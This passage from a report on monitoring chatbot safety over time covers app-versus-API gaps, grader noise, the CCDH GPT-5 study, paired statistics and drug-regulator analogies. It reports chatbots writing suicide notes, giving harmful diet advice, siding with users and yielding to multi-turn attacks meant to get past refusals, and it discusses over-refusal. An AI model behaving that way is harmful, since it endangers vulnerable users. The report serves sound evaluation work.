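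Some gaps were much larger than that average. On a test of whether a model sides with whoever is telling the story, Claude Haiku 4.5 did 28.4 points better through the API than in the app. Which of two versions does better can also depend on the surface. On a test of social bias, GPT-5.4 Thinking scored higher than GPT-5.3 Instant through the API (92.8% to 91.5%) but lower in the app (90.8% to 93.9%). Differences this small may be partly noise, but a monitor that used only the API could have reported an improvement while app users were getting something worse.

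A monitor may not be able to imitate the app through the API. Wang and colleagues tried this by adding publicly circulated copies of the apps' system prompts, but the average absolute gap between the apps and the API only went from 6.5 points to 6.4. Changing the temperature and the amount of reasoning didn't reliably close the gap either. They could not confirm that the apps and the API used the same model version, and an outside monitor can't either, so some of the gap may come from differences between the models.

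The gap between the API and the app doesn't always run in the same direction, so no fixed correction will remove it. *LLM Spirals of Delusion* (Kirgis, Hawriluk and colleagues, 2026) used an AI model to play a user with delusional or conspiratorial beliefs in 56 conversations of twenty turns each. Research assistants pasted its messages into ChatGPT by hand for half of the conversations, and the other half ran through the API. GPT-4o showed nearly twice as much harmful behaviour through the API as in the app, and in the app it referred the user to outside help forty times as often. GPT-5 did slightly worse in the app than through the API. Each combination of model and surface had only fourteen conversations, so the sizes of these gaps are rough.

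A Canadian audit shows how to report the two surfaces separately. Steel, Owen and Bridgman (2026), in *Online Harms AI Audit*, had an AI attacker try to coax harmful content out of four companies' chatbots over several turns, in English and French. With about sixty attacks on each system, these are the shares that succeeded in full:

| Chatbot | API | Web app |
|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT | 62% | 38% |
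| Gemini | 62% | 67% |
| Meta AI | No public API | 5% |

Only 2% of attacks on Claude's API succeeded, and its app also resisted well. Gemini's five-point difference amounts to about three attacks and could easily be chance. ChatGPT's difference is too large to put down to chance, but Steel and colleagues say they can't tell how much of it comes from the app's extra safeguards and how much from a difference in models. They tested GPT-5.3-chat through the API, while the app was mostly serving GPT-5.3-mini, and sometimes GPT-5.5. The attacks also simulate a determined user with some skill at getting past refusals, so they are poor evidence of how the products treat someone in distress who simply asks for help.

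To compare the app with the API, Wang and colleagues used new accounts on the same subscription tier, turned off memory and chat history, and opened a fresh browser for each round of questions. They sent each question to the app and the API within seconds of each other, turned off web search where they could, and stripped the formatting from the answers before scoring them. These precautions make the comparison cleaner, but they also make the test less like a long-standing user's experience. For example, OpenAI has worked on "safety summaries" that help ChatGPT recognise a risk of self-harm that becomes clear only over time. A test that sends one message to a new account would probably miss any benefit from them.

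### Settings and graders

Before looking for causes, a monitor can check its test by running the whole test twice on the same model. Kaplan (2026) calls this a null test in *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models*. The difference between the two runs should be close to zero. Chen and colleagues did something similar in 2023, asking each version of GPT-3.5 the same opinion questions twice. Between runs, 2.8% of the March version's answers changed, as did 7.0% of the June version's. Between the March and June versions, 27% of answers changed, far more than the model's randomness could explain.

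The amount of reasoning a model does before it answers is the setting most likely to mislead a monitor. Kaplan trained a small open-weight model, Qwen3.5-9B, on medical advice and varied the share that was subtly harmful. With reasoning off, the model's answers got steadily worse as the harmful share rose. But they looked no worse than those of a copy trained only on correct advice when reasoning was on, even if three-quarters of the training advice was harmful. Kaplan damaged this model on purpose, and a large commercial model might behave differently, but the result suggests that a provider could expose an old problem by lowering the default amount of reasoning, without retraining the model.

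To check whether changed default settings explain a lower score, the monitor can run the test once with the provider's current defaults and once with every setting fixed at its old value. If only the first run shows a fall, the new defaults are the likely cause. This would still be a regression in the product, because people who get those defaults are getting worse answers, but it would be wrong to announce that the model itself had deteriorated.

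Li's method of rescoring a fixed set of answers will detect a grader that has changed. Before publishing a result, a monitor can also have one grader rescore all the answers from both dates, shuffled together with the dates removed. Kaplan argues that the grader doesn't need to be perfect. If it makes the same mistakes on answers from both dates, they should mostly cancel, unless the model changed only in ways the grader can't detect.

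Human graders are imperfect too. Kirgis and colleagues had two research assistants grade the same conversations, and the assistants' scores for individual behaviours had a correlation of only 0.41. OpenAI reported that mental health clinicians agreed 71% to 77% of the time about whether a response was desirable. With that much disagreement, a gap of a few points between two models can appear because different people graded them, or because the graders knew which model was which.

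### Policy changes and over-refusal

A provider may have changed the behaviour on purpose. The *GPT-5 System Card* (2025) describes how OpenAI trained earlier models either to help fully or to refuse, but trained GPT-5 to give safe-completions. A model trained this way might answer a question about overdoses with general facts and a warning, where an older one would have refused. If the monitor counts any answer except a refusal as a failure, the model's score will fall even if the new answers are harmless.

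The monitor should read the provider's release notes and model spec, and score how dangerous an answer is separately from whether the model refused. A deliberate change can still be a loss of safety, since the provider's intentions don't make an answer less harmful. But if the model gives dangerous detail only because a new policy allows it, the monitor should say that rather than claim the model broke, which the provider could easily disprove.

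A monitor needs to measure over-refusal, the refusal of harmless requests, separately. It can pair each dangerous prompt with a harmless one that looks like it, such as a question from a parent who wants to know the warning signs of self-harm. Suppose a model's refusals of dangerous prompts fall from 95% to 90%, and its refusals of the harmless ones fall from 20% to 5%. The provider has probably made the model more willing to answer in general, and people may reasonably disagree about whether that was a good trade. If refusals of the harmless prompts instead stay at 20%, the model has become worse at recognising danger.

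Steel and colleagues chose not to measure over-refusal. They argue that an overcautious product already loses users to competitors, while a company rarely loses a customer when its chatbot harms someone. This is a fair reason to look for dangerous answers first, but it works less well for a monitor comparing two dates. The monitor needs the rates of both dangerous answers and over-refusal to tell whether a change is a real loss of safety. Steel and colleagues credit Meta AI's 5% to a classifier that blocks requests "bluntly", and that classifier may also block people who need help.

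### GPT-5 against GPT-4o

Several of these problems arose together in October 2025, when the Center for Countering Digital Hate (CCDH), a campaign group, published a report called *The Illusion of AI Safety*. CCDH had sent the same 120 prompts about self-harm, suicide, eating disorders and substance abuse to GPT-5 and its predecessor, GPT-4o. Quinn's *Safety Study Finds GPT-5 Encourages 99% of Harmful Chats* reports that the researchers judged 63 of GPT-5's answers harmful (53%), against 52 of GPT-4o's (43%). CCDH blamed safe-completions. It also urged EU regulators to intervene, according to MLex's *OpenAI’s latest model provides more harmful responses, NGO’s research says* (2025). OpenAI replied that CCDH had tested the API rather than ChatGPT and had missed an early-October update to the model.

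Neither objection deals with the possibility that the difference was chance. If the two sets of answers were independent, the standard error of the difference would be:

√(0.525 × 0.475 / 120 + 0.433 × 0.567 / 120) ≈ 0.064

The difference is 9.2 percentage points, with a 95% confidence interval from about −3 to +22. The p-value is about 0.16, so two equally safe models would produce a gap at least this large, in either direction, about one time in six. By the usual standard, the totals don't show that GPT-5 was worse.

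However, both models got the same prompts, so the two sets of answers were not independent, and the variation between prompts adds noise to the calculation above. A paired test removes this noise. The standard one for yes-or-no verdicts is McNemar's test, which uses only the prompts on which the two models got different verdicts. If the models are equally safe, each of these prompts is as likely to go against GPT-5 as against GPT-4o.

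GPT-5 had eleven more harmful answers than GPT-4o, so eleven more of the tosses must have gone against it. How surprising that is depends on how many tosses there were:

| Prompts with different verdicts | Only GPT-5 harmful | Only GPT-4o harmful | Exact p-value |
|---|---|---|---|
| 11 | 11 | 0 | 0.001 |
| 25 | 18 | 7 | 0.043 |
| 27 | 19 | 8 | 0.052 |
| 41 | 26 | 15 | 0.12 |
| 61 | 36 | 25 | 0.20 |

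The result is significant at the 5% level only if the verdict changed on 25 or fewer of the 120 prompts. The number of changed verdicts must be odd because the two columns differ by eleven. Every row of the table is consistent with the totals of 63 and 52.

It is hard to guess which row is right. When Chen and colleagues compared versions of the same model on medical exam questions, 12% of GPT-4's answers changed and 28% of GPT-3.5's did. At those rates, about 15 or 33 of the 120 prompts would change, one on each side of the line. Only the 120 pairs of verdicts can show which row is right, so a monitor that uses the same prompts twice should publish its verdicts prompt by prompt to let others run this test.

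The sample was also small for a gap of this size. To have an 80% chance of detecting it, CCDH would have needed about 460 prompts per model with an unpaired test. With a paired test, about 190 would have been enough if a fifth of the verdicts changed between models.

OpenAI's point about the API was relevant, because the API and the app can differ a lot, but it was an incomplete defence. CCDH had also tested the ChatGPT app, on 16 September 2025, using an account for an invented 13-year-old girl in Dublin. CCDH's *OpenAI fails to respond to 19 out of 20 reports* describes how the app wrote fictional suicide notes for her and gave instructions for very low-calorie diets, sometimes after the researchers said it was for a presentation. The app's safeguards therefore did not prevent harmful answers, but the test had no GPT-4o comparison, so it is not evidence that the app had got worse.

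The API also offered more than one GPT-5. According to the system card, developers got direct access to the "thinking" models, which reason at length, but GPT-4o's direct successor was the faster "gpt-5-main". Kirgis and colleagues used a separate API name, "gpt-5-chat-latest", which OpenAI provided for testing the model in ChatGPT. "GPT-5 through the API" could therefore mean quite different models, so a published comparison should give the exact identifier.

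The missed update was real. OpenAI had released its retrained GPT-5 on 3 October, eleven days before the report came out. OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT-5 System Card* (2025), published on 27 October, compares the versions before and after. These are the shares of answers that OpenAI's automated graders did not find unsafe:

| Test | 15 August version | 3 October version |
|---|---|---|
| Self-harm instructions | 80.5% | 89.0% |
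| Self-harm intent | 87.4% | 93.3% |
| Emotional reliance | 50.7% | 97.6% |
| Mental health | 27.3% | 92.6% |

The last two rows exaggerate the improvement, because OpenAI built those tests from cases its existing models handled badly. The self-harm rows are more informative. Unsafe answers to requests for self-harm instructions fell from 19.5% to 11%, so the update helped a good deal but left a substantial problem on these deliberately hard prompts.

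The addendum has no column for GPT-4o, so it can't show whether the August version was worse than the model it replaced, as CCDH claimed. OpenAI had clinicians compare GPT-5 with GPT-4o on self-harm and suicide, and they found 52% fewer undesired answers from GPT-5, but they rated the updated version. For the version before the update, OpenAI's best evidence is the original system card, where gpt-5-main did worse than GPT-4o in several areas and better in others. The declines that OpenAI called statistically significant were in threatening hate speech and sexual exploitation, and it discussed no decline in self-harm.

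Independent tests also suggest that the date of testing mattered a great deal. Kirgis and colleagues tested "gpt-5-chat-latest" in early October and compared the results with those of SpiralBench, an earlier project that had run the same fourteen opening prompts in mid-August. In August the model showed about ten times as much harmful behaviour as helpful behaviour, and by early October the balance had reversed. The update of 3 October is a plausible cause, though nobody has confirmed it. A monitor that tested in August and published in mid-October would have reported behaviour that the model had largely stopped showing.

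CCDH could still fairly claim that GPT-5, through the API, gave harmful answers to about half of its prompts (95% interval 44% to 61%). That figure doesn't depend on any comparison with GPT-4o. CCDH could also claim that GPT-5 was much more likely to encourage the user to continue, which it did in 99% of its answers, against 9% for GPT-4o. That difference is too large to plausibly be chance. Whether the encouragement is harmful depends on what the model was offering. In one of CCDH's examples from the app, ChatGPT described an extreme diet and then offered to plan a safer one.

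The evidence did not justify saying that ChatGPT had become more dangerous than it was with GPT-4o. The rise from 52 to 63 was a good reason to run more prompts in the app on the current version, and the 3 October update made that more urgent.

### Complaints and polls

User complaints are easy to collect and to count in a poll. In November 2026, the website Android Authority published a reader poll on whether Google's Gemini had got worse in recent months. *Google has a growing Gemini problem that readers find hard to ignore* (Walker, 2026) reported more than 1,200 votes. Over 60% of voters said it had, just under 20% said it hadn't, and most of the rest weren't sure.

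The 1,200 voters were readers who chose to answer a poll on whether Gemini had declined, on a site that had just reported complaints that it was getting "dumber". People with a grievance are more likely to vote, so the voters weren't a random sample of Gemini users, and the margin of error of about three percentage points for a random sample of that size doesn't apply. The poll also didn't specify a behaviour, a version or a date to compare against, so a monitor would have nothing to retest.

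People can also sincerely report a decline that didn't happen. Narayanan and Kapoor write that a popular explanation for the complaints of 2023 is that people notice more of a chatbot's limitations the more they use it. They add that even a neutral change in behaviour can break a user's carefully worked-out prompts, which feels just like a loss of ability.

Complaints are also mostly about usefulness rather than safety. The Gemini users Walker quotes were unhappy about short answers and poor value. A person in crisis who got a bad answer is much less likely to post about it, and someone who wanted dangerous instructions and received them has no reason to complain. A lack of complaints is therefore almost no evidence that a model is still safe.

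Complaints are most useful for deciding what to test and when. Developers were complaining about Claude Code, for example, before its faults became known in April 2026. If many people independently describe the same fault from the same week, a monitor should run its prompts at once and closely check its saved answers from that week. When it publishes, it can mention the complaints as its reason for looking, but they shouldn't make it much more confident in a result that the tests don't support.

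### A checklist before publication

A monitor that has found a significant fall can work through these checks in order, starting with the cheapest:

1. Run the test twice on the current model. If the two runs differ by nearly as much as March and June did, stop.
2. Mix the answers from both dates, hide the dates, and have one grader rescore them all. Have a person read every answer whose verdict changed, or a random sample if there are too many.
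3. Apply a paired test to the prompts used on both dates, and prepare the verdicts for release prompt by prompt.
4. Repeat the test with the provider's default settings and with the old settings fixed, including the amount of reasoning.
5. Write new prompts on the same subject, in other words and if possible another language, and run them on both versions if the old one is still available. Add harmless look-alikes to measure over-refusal.
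6. Test the surface that the claim is about. A claim about ChatGPT needs a test in ChatGPT, preferably with a baseline from the app as well. If only API results exist, limit the claim to the API.
7. Read the provider's release notes and model spec for a deliberate change or a fix since the last test.
8. Ask a second team to repeat the work with its own accounts, grader and prompts. If it only reruns the first team's code, it will repeat the first team's mistakes. Give it the saved answers from the earlier date, because it can't collect a new baseline for a model that has gone.
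9. Retest in the last day or two before publication. If the behaviour has recovered, the earlier regression may still be worth reporting, with the dates on which it was present and the date on which it was no longer there.

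## How drug regulators publicise unconfirmed warnings

A monitor can complete all of these checks and still be unsure whether a model has got worse. Drug regulators often face the same uncertainty about medicines, and they have published warnings despite it for decades. Trials before approval typically involve a few thousand people, so a side effect that harms one patient in 20,000 usually appears only once the medicine is on sale. Pharmacovigilance, the monitoring of medicines after approval, relies heavily on reports from doctors, patients and manufacturers who suspect that a drug has hurt someone.

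### From report to action

The European Medicines Agency (EMA) describes the EU's procedure in its *Guideline on good pharmacovigilance practices (GVP) Module IX* (2017). It defines a signal as information that suggests a new and possibly causal link between a medicine and an event, and that is likely enough to justify checking. A signal goes through five stages:

1. Detection. Staff search the reports, often with the help of statistics. EMA recommends doing this at least every six months.
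2. Validation. Whoever found the signal checks whether regulators already know about the reaction, how strong the evidence is and how much the reaction matters to patients.
3. Confirmation. The expert or national authority responsible for the drug has 30 days to decide whether the EU's safety committee should examine the signal.
4. Assessment. The committee reviews all the evidence it can get, including data from the manufacturer.
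5. Recommendation. The committee may call for a new warning in the leaflet, further studies, restrictions on the drug or no action at all.

At the validation stage, the most persuasive reports describe a reaction that began after the patient took the drug, ended when they stopped taking it and returned when they took it again. If the provider still offers both the old and the new snapshot, an AI monitor can run a similar test by switching between them and checking whether the bad answers stop and return.

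### The proportional reporting ratio

Regulators receive too many reports to study each one closely, so they use statistics to decide where to look first. A common choice is the proportional reporting ratio (PRR). It compares the share of one drug's reports that mention a particular event with the share for all other drugs. EMA's *Guideline on the Use of Statistical Signal Detection Methods* (2006), a draft from the early days of the EU's database, gives the formula:

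PRR = [A / (A + B)] / [C / (C + D)]

Suppose a database holds 400 reports about a new painkiller, and 12 of them mention liver damage. It also holds 50,000 reports about other drugs, and 300 of those mention liver damage.

| | Liver damage | Other events | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| New painkiller | A = 12 | B = 388 | 400 |
| All other drugs | C = 300 | D = 49,700 | 50,000 |

Liver damage makes up 3% of the painkiller's reports and 0.6% of the others, so the PRR is 0.03 / 0.006 = 5.

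*Use of proportional reporting ratios (PRRs) for signal generation* (Evans, Waller and Davis, 2001) proposed three minimum criteria for a signal: at least three cases, a PRR of at least 2, and a chi-squared value of at least 4. Chi-squared measures how far the counts are from what would be expected if the drug and the event were unrelated, and a value of 4 corresponds roughly to the 5% significance level. In the example, chi-squared is about 37. Some researchers instead require the lower end of the PRR's 95% confidence interval to be above 1. The interval here runs from about 2.8 to 8.8, so the painkiller would be flagged under either rule. *Conducting and interpreting disproportionality analyses derived from spontaneous reporting systems* lists both rules among those that researchers use most.

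The PRR still doesn't show that the painkiller damages livers, or even that liver damage is common among people who take it. The database has no count of users, so the 12 cases could have come from a thousand patients or from ten million. Publicity can also raise the ratio. If a newspaper story about the painkiller prompts doctors to report 12 more old cases, the PRR jumps from 5 to 9.7, although the drug is no less safe than before. Sometimes the illness being treated causes the reported harm, as when people who take a drug for liver disease report liver trouble.

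A ratio can also be misleadingly low. Suppose the comparison group has 50,000 reports, 300 of them liver reports, and one notorious drug accounts for 1,000 of the total and 250 of the liver reports. Another drug with 4 liver reports out of 400 would have a PRR of only 1.7 and be missed. With the notorious drug removed from the comparison group, the other drug's PRR would be 9.8.

The thresholds are low on purpose. Evans and colleagues applied theirs to 15 new drugs in Britain and got 481 signals. On further evaluation, 70% were side effects that doctors already knew about, 13% probably came from the patients' illness, and only 17% needed more investigation. One way to screen the signals is to repeat the analysis in another country's database, where reporting habits differ. The editorial *Pharmacoepidemiology in chronic diseases* recommends this, but only one of the nine database studies it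 discusses did so.

### The FDA's quarterly list

In 2007 the US Congress passed a law requiring the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) to publish its potential signals every quarter. The first list, published on 5 September 2008, named 20 drugs with signals that the FDA had identified between January and March, according to The Tan Sheet's *First drug safety report*. The public therefore learned of some of these signals more than five months after the FDA identified them.

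On the page that hosts its *New Safety Information or Potential Signals of Serious Risks* lists, the FDA says twice that listing a drug doesn't mean it has concluded that the drug carries the risk. It also says it is not suggesting that patients stop taking the drug while it investigates, and it refers anyone with questions to their doctor.

The FDA list for January to March 2026 has twenty entries, each with the product, the suspected risk and the state of the investigation. By 4 June the FDA had closed two without action, including one about seizures after Beyfortus, an injection that protects babies against a lung infection. It was still evaluating the other eighteen. The entries don't include the number of reports the FDA received or the possible size of the risk, so a reader can't tell a strong signal from a weak one.

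The FDA follows up in public. It keeps each entry on the page until it has finished its evaluation and either acted or decided that no action is needed, which can take years. The FDA updated its list for July to September 2023 as recently as 13 March 2026.

Because the lists are complete and the outcomes are public, outsiders can check what happened to the signals. *Characterization and corroboration of safety signals* (2022) followed 603 signals that the FDA published from 2008 to 2019. By December 2021 the agency had resolved 413, and 322 of those (78%) had led to regulatory action, nearly always a change to the drug's label. Even if none of the unresolved signals led to action, more than half of the 603 did.

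This record is better than the disclaimers might suggest, but regulatory action doesn't prove that the drug was to blame. Of 57 resolved signals with relevant published research, only 17 had at least one study that supported the FDA's decision. The agency may have had unpublished evidence or added some warnings as a precaution. *Drug safety assessment in clinical trials* points out that no generally accepted standard exists for separating true drug signals from false ones, so it is hard to say how many of the 322 were right.

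### The European timetable

EMA also publishes signals before it has assessed them, but it gives dates for what happens next. EMA's *Questions & answers on signal management* (2026) sets out the schedule for signals that reach the safety committee:

| When | What happens |
|---|---|
| The week before the committee meets | EMA tells companies which signals the committee will discuss |
| Usually the Monday of the meeting | EMA publishes the draft agenda, which lists the signals |
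| Within two working days of the committee's first decision | EMA sends its initial report to the companies that must supply more data |
| The next two months, usually | Those companies send in the data |
| A further 60 days, usually | The committee assesses the data, and the companies can comment on a draft |
| Within a month of each meeting | EMA publishes the committee's recommendations |

The last deadline sometimes slips. EMA's *Expected publication dates of PRAC recommendations on safety signals* (2025) lists 6 January 2026 as the publication date for the results of a meeting that ended on 27 November 2025, 40 days earlier. But many signals don't need the full schedule. *A description of signals during the first 18 months*, which covers the committee's early work, reports that the committee made 43% of its decisions at the first meeting on a signal. The median time to a decision was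 30 days and the longest was 273.

Like the FDA, EMA warns readers not to treat a signal as proof that a medicine caused an adverse event. EMA's *Signal management* explains that the patient's illness, or another medicine they were taking, could have caused it.

### The British pill warning of 1995

Disclaimers and careful advice don't always work. On 18 October 1995 the Committee on Safety of Medicines, which advised the British government, wrote to about 27,000 family doctors about contraceptive pills. Three new studies had found that "third-generation" pills, which contain desogestrel or gestodene, carried about twice the risk of a blood clot of older pills. About 1.5 million women, half the country's pill users, were taking third-generation pills.

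The absolute risk was small. Jeremy Bray, an MP who defended the committee in a debate recorded in Hansard (1996), put it at 5 clots a year per 100,000 women who took no pill, 15 on the older pills and 30 on the newer ones. On those figures, moving all 1.5 million women on the newer pills to older ones would have prevented about 225 clots a year. Bray himself estimated 75 to 150, with one or two deaths.

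The committee's members received about 150 pages of evidence on 12 October and met the next day. A press conference followed on 19 October, the day after the letter. The committee advised that nobody needed to stop taking the pill, but its press release also said women on the newer pills should generally change brand. On 26 October it sent doctors a second letter to calm the alarm. Scotland's chief medical officer later called the decision to publicise the warning so hurriedly "an error of judgment".

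Del Bono, Francesconi and Best (2011), in *Health Information and Health Outcomes*, estimated that conceptions rose by about 7% after the warning and abortions by about 9%. Women under 25 and poorer women accounted for most of the effect. Official statistics show about 13,600 more abortions in England and Wales in 1996 than in 1995, though the warning may not explain all of them. One provider, the British Pregnancy Advisory Service, reported performing 800 extra abortions after the scare, according to The Independent's *The risks of telling all*.

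Some of the women who became pregnant had surely ignored the committee's advice and stopped taking the pill, but others may have followed it and become pregnant because they switched brands incorrectly. *The impact of the October 1995 'pill scare' on oral contraceptive use* (1997) found from prescription records that the number of women prescribed the pill hardly changed, and that most of the movement was from newer pills to older ones. The study recommends that any future warning explain the risk of switching incorrectly. Prescriptions don't show whether women took the pills, so we can't tell from these records how many pregnancies came from stopping and how many from switching.

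The British warning caused a good deal of harm, but it was probably right. Del Bono and colleagues describe the studies behind it as later disproved. But according to *A Tale as Old as Time*, by the end of 1998 three major studies without industry sponsorship had found a higher risk of clots with the newer pills, while three sponsored studies had not. When European regulators reviewed the question again in 2013, they still estimated a higher risk, at 9 to 12 clots a year per 10,000 women, against 5 to 7 for the older pills.

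A later pill scare in France had a much better outcome. Prescrire, a French journal about medicines, reports that use of third- and fourth-generation pills fell by 45% between 2012 and 2013, as women switched to older pills, implants and intrauterine devices. Hospital admissions for clots in the lungs fell by 11%, or 341 admissions, among women of child-bearing age, with no similar fall among men of the same age or older women. The French regulator thought the change in contraception might explain the fall. The contrast with Britain suggests that the outcome depends heavily on whether people have a safe alternative and know how to switch to it.

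### A stroke signal that faded

On 13 January 2023 the FDA and the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) announced a possible link between Pfizer's updated ("bivalent") COVID-19 vaccine and strokes in people aged 65 and over. Of about 550,000 vaccinated people of that age in one CDC monitoring system, about 130 had a stroke in the first three weeks after vaccination, more than in the following three weeks. A comparison like this can trigger a warning because there were unusually many strokes in the early weeks or unusually few in the later ones.

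The agencies named the other databases they had checked, including those of Medicare and the Department of Veterans Affairs, and said none showed the same pattern. They thought a real risk was very unlikely but said they were publishing anyway to be open. They advised people to keep getting vaccinated.

*Stroke Risk After COVID-19 Bivalent Vaccination Among US Older Adults* (Lu et al., 2024) later examined 11,001 Medicare patients who had a stroke after a bivalent COVID vaccine. It found no significant increase in stroke risk from the COVID vaccine alone. Risk rose slightly among people who received a high-dose or adjuvanted flu vaccine on the same day, and the researchers thought the flu vaccine was the more likely cause.

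The signal was probably a false alarm, but anyone who followed the agencies' advice would have lost nothing. Unlike the FDA's quarterly list, the notice also included the evidence both for and against the signal.

### Rosiglitazone and rofecoxib

Rosiglitazone, a diabetes drug that GlaxoSmithKline sold as Avandia, is the closest case to that of an AI monitor because the warning came from outsiders. In May 2007 Nissen and Wolski published *Effect of Rosiglitazone on the Risk of Myocardial Infarction and Death from Cardiovascular Causes*, which combined the results of 42 trials. They had only summary figures, many from a website where the company posted its trial results. The odds of a heart attack were 43% higher with the drug (95% confidence interval 3% to 98%).

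That interval only just excludes no effect, and the result depended on how the trials were combined. Adding them up gives 86 heart attacks among about 15,600 patients on rosiglitazone (0.55%) and 72 among about 12,300 others (0.59%), which makes the drug look slightly safer. The increase appears when patients are compared only with others in the same trial. This is the right method because some trials enrolled much sicker people than others. An AI monitor would make the same mistake as adding up the trials if it compared a model's overall scores on two dates when the mix of easy and hard prompts had changed.

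The FDA issued a safety alert about rosiglitazone on the day Nissen and Wolski's paper came out in 2007, and added its most prominent kind of warning to the label that November. In September 2010 it severely restricted the drug, and European regulators suspended it. The FDA lifted most of its restrictions in November 2013, after experts re-examined a large trial and found no clear increase in heart attacks. *Updating insights into rosiglitazone and cardiovascular risk through shared data* (Wallach et al., 2020) used records of individual patients and found a smaller, statistically uncertain increase in heart attacks than the 2007 paper had. It found a clearer increase in a combined measure of heart problems and deaths, largely because of heart failure. Nissen and Wolski had been right to raise the alarm about the drug's effect on the heart, but thirteen years later their specific claim about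 heart attacks had still not been firmly established.

Rofecoxib, a painkiller that Merck sold as Vioxx, shows the harm that delay can do. In a trial published in 2000, heart attacks were four to five times as common with rofecoxib as with naproxen, an older painkiller. Merck argued that naproxen was protecting the heart, and the trial couldn't rule this out because nobody in it took a placebo. The FDA added information about the heart risk to the label in April 2002. Merck withdrew the drug on 30 September 2004, after another trial found that heart attacks, strokes and similar events were about twice as common with rofecoxib as with a placebo.

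*Risk of cardiovascular events and rofecoxib* (Jüni et al., 2004) combined the trials of rofecoxib in the order their results became available. By the end of 2000, the combined data showed more than twice the risk of a heart attack, with a p-value of 0.01. A 2005 analysis led by FDA scientist David Graham estimated that the drug had caused between 88,000 and 140,000 extra cases of serious heart disease in the United States. An earlier warning could have prevented only some of these cases, because the estimate covers all the years the drug was on sale. Even so, the number is large enough that waiting for certainty looks like a poor general policy.

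### What an AI monitor can copy

Drug regulators' most useful habit is labelling each finding to show how far they have checked it. The wording of their labels is less useful. When EMA calls a signal "confirmed", it means only that the safety committee should look at it, but most people would think it means the danger is real. A monitor writing for the public should choose labels that readers will understand correctly without a glossary.

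A monitor can also keep a public list of every signal it has announced, with the date and outcome, and leave false alarms on the list. If forty signals have led to twenty-five replicated regressions and fifteen false alarms, readers know roughly how much to trust the next one. The list should improve on the FDA's by giving the number of prompts and the size of the change.

The advice to users needs as much thought as the finding. Ideally, it should be sensible whether or not the signal turns out to be real, as the advice to keep getting vaccinated was in 2023. If a chatbot seems to have become worse at handling self-harm, the monitor can print a crisis-line number in the notice and suggest that people in danger call it instead of relying on any chatbot, which is good advice even if the chatbot is fine. Before suggesting that users move to another product, the monitor should test how that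 product answers the same prompts, because it may be riskier.

The PRR could also help a monitor that collects complaints about several chatbots. If self-harm comes up in 3% of the complaints about one chatbot and 0.6% of the complaints about the rest, the monitor has a reason to test that chatbot first. News coverage would distort this ratio just as it distorts drug reports, and a companion app that attracts lonely users would probably have a high ratio even if it responded to them well.

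### Where the comparison breaks down

EU law obliges a drug manufacturer to supply the data that the safety committee asks for, and the FDA can require a new label. An outside monitor can only ask the AI provider what changed, and the provider may not answer, so some of the monitor's signals will never get a firm explanation, however long it waits.

Drugs also stay the same while regulators investigate them. A pill on sale in October 1995 had the same ingredients as one on sale that July, so a warning based on older data still applied to it. The European schedule allows roughly four months for data and assessment, which would be far too slow for many AI models, because the monitor could publish a warning about a model that nobody was using any more. DeepSeek, for example, changed the model behind "deepseek-chat" three times in the four months after 21 August 2025.

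A monitor can get new evidence much faster than a drug regulator can. Regulators can't ethically give thousands of people a suspect drug to see who has a heart attack, so they rely on voluntary reports and trials that take years. A monitor can send several hundred new prompts to a chatbot in an afternoon without endangering anyone. It therefore has less excuse than a regulator for publishing a result it has seen only once, although how much more evidence it needs also depends on the harm that waiting might do.

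Finally, when a drug warning reaches patients, a doctor or pharmacist can usually explain it. The British committee wrote to 27,000 doctors and still caused a panic. Chatbot users have nobody to explain a warning to them, and most will learn of a monitor's finding from a headline.

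## How much evidence is enough to publish

A simple rule from decision theory can weigh the risk of publishing a false alarm against the risk of keeping quiet about a real regression. Let p be the probability that the regression is real, H the benefit of publishing now if it is, and F the cost of publishing if it isn't. Compared with not publishing, the monitor can expect to gain:

pH − (1 − p)F

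This is above zero, and the monitor should publish, when:

p > F / (F + H)

If H is 4 and F is 8, a false report does twice as much harm as a true one does good, so the monitor needs to be more than 67% sure that the model got worse before publishing. The units don't matter, because only the ratio of F to H affects the answer.

Users get most of the benefit from publication. Someone who relies on a chatbot in a crisis can look for help elsewhere, and a company that built a product on the API can add its own safeguards. H includes only the benefit that publication adds to a private warning, so H is small if the provider would have fixed the fault within days anyway.

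A false report also harms users, because some will leave a service that was helping them. The provider loses customers and has its engineers look for a fault that doesn't exist. Fewer people will believe the monitor's next warning, which may be true.

A monitor's own interests can distort this calculation. Mistakes damage its reputation, but it gets little of the benefit when it is right, so a cautious organisation will tend to wait too long. A journalist with an exclusive story has an incentive to publish too early. Both should estimate H and F for everyone affected, and write the numbers down before seeing the results.

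### The probability that a flagged regression is real

The p in this rule is not a test's p-value. A result significant at the 5% level can easily be more likely false than true, because real regressions are rare.

Suppose 2% of a monitor's tests concern a behaviour that got worse. Each test has an 80% chance of detecting a real regression and a 5% chance of flagging one when nothing has changed. Out of 1,000 tests, 20 concern a real regression, and the monitor detects 16 of them. The other 980 produce 49 false alarms. Only 16 of the 65 flagged regressions, or about 25%, are real.

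Suppose a second team independently repeats all 65 tests with the same power and threshold. On average, it will confirm 12.8 of the 16 real regressions and 2.45 of the 49 false alarms, so about 84% of the results that pass both tests are real.

The answer depends heavily on how common regressions are:

| Tests that concern a real regression | Real after one flagged result | Real after one independent replication |
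|---|---|---|
| 0.5% | 7% | 56% |
| 2% | 25% | 84% |
| 10% | 64% | 97% |

The 2% is a guess, but studies of API changes give a rough idea of the scale. Log-probability tracking by Chauvin and colleagues flagged changes in about 1% of endpoints a week, and their later, token-efficient method flagged changes in nearly 5% a week. Many of those changes probably did not harm any particular safety behaviour, so 2% may be too high for a routine weekly test. However, both methods could miss a new safety classifier.

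When an event is rare enough, even an excellent test produces mostly false alarms. *Detecting Bioterror Attacks by Screening Blood Donors* considers testing all donated blood for signs of an attack. If there were one attack a year, about 3.7 donations a year would correctly test positive. A test that cleared 99.99% of uninfected donations would still raise 1,390 false alarms a year.

A replication helps this much only if it is independent. Suppose a fifth of the 49 false alarms came from a faulty grader, and the second team used the same grader. The false alarms caused by the grader would all pass the replication, and only about 52% of the confirmed results would be real, instead of 84%. A stricter significance level can't fix this, because it reduces only the false alarms that arise by chance.

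### Publishing now or waiting

The rule so far compares publishing with not publishing, but a monitor can also wait for a replication. Suppose this takes a week and reduces the benefit by a quarter, so H falls from 4 to 3. The replication detects 90% of real regressions (its sensitivity) and clears 95% of unchanged models (its specificity). The monitor will publish only if the replication confirms the result.

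If p is 0.6, the expected gains are:

- **Publish now:** 0.6 × 4 − 0.4 × 8 = −0.8
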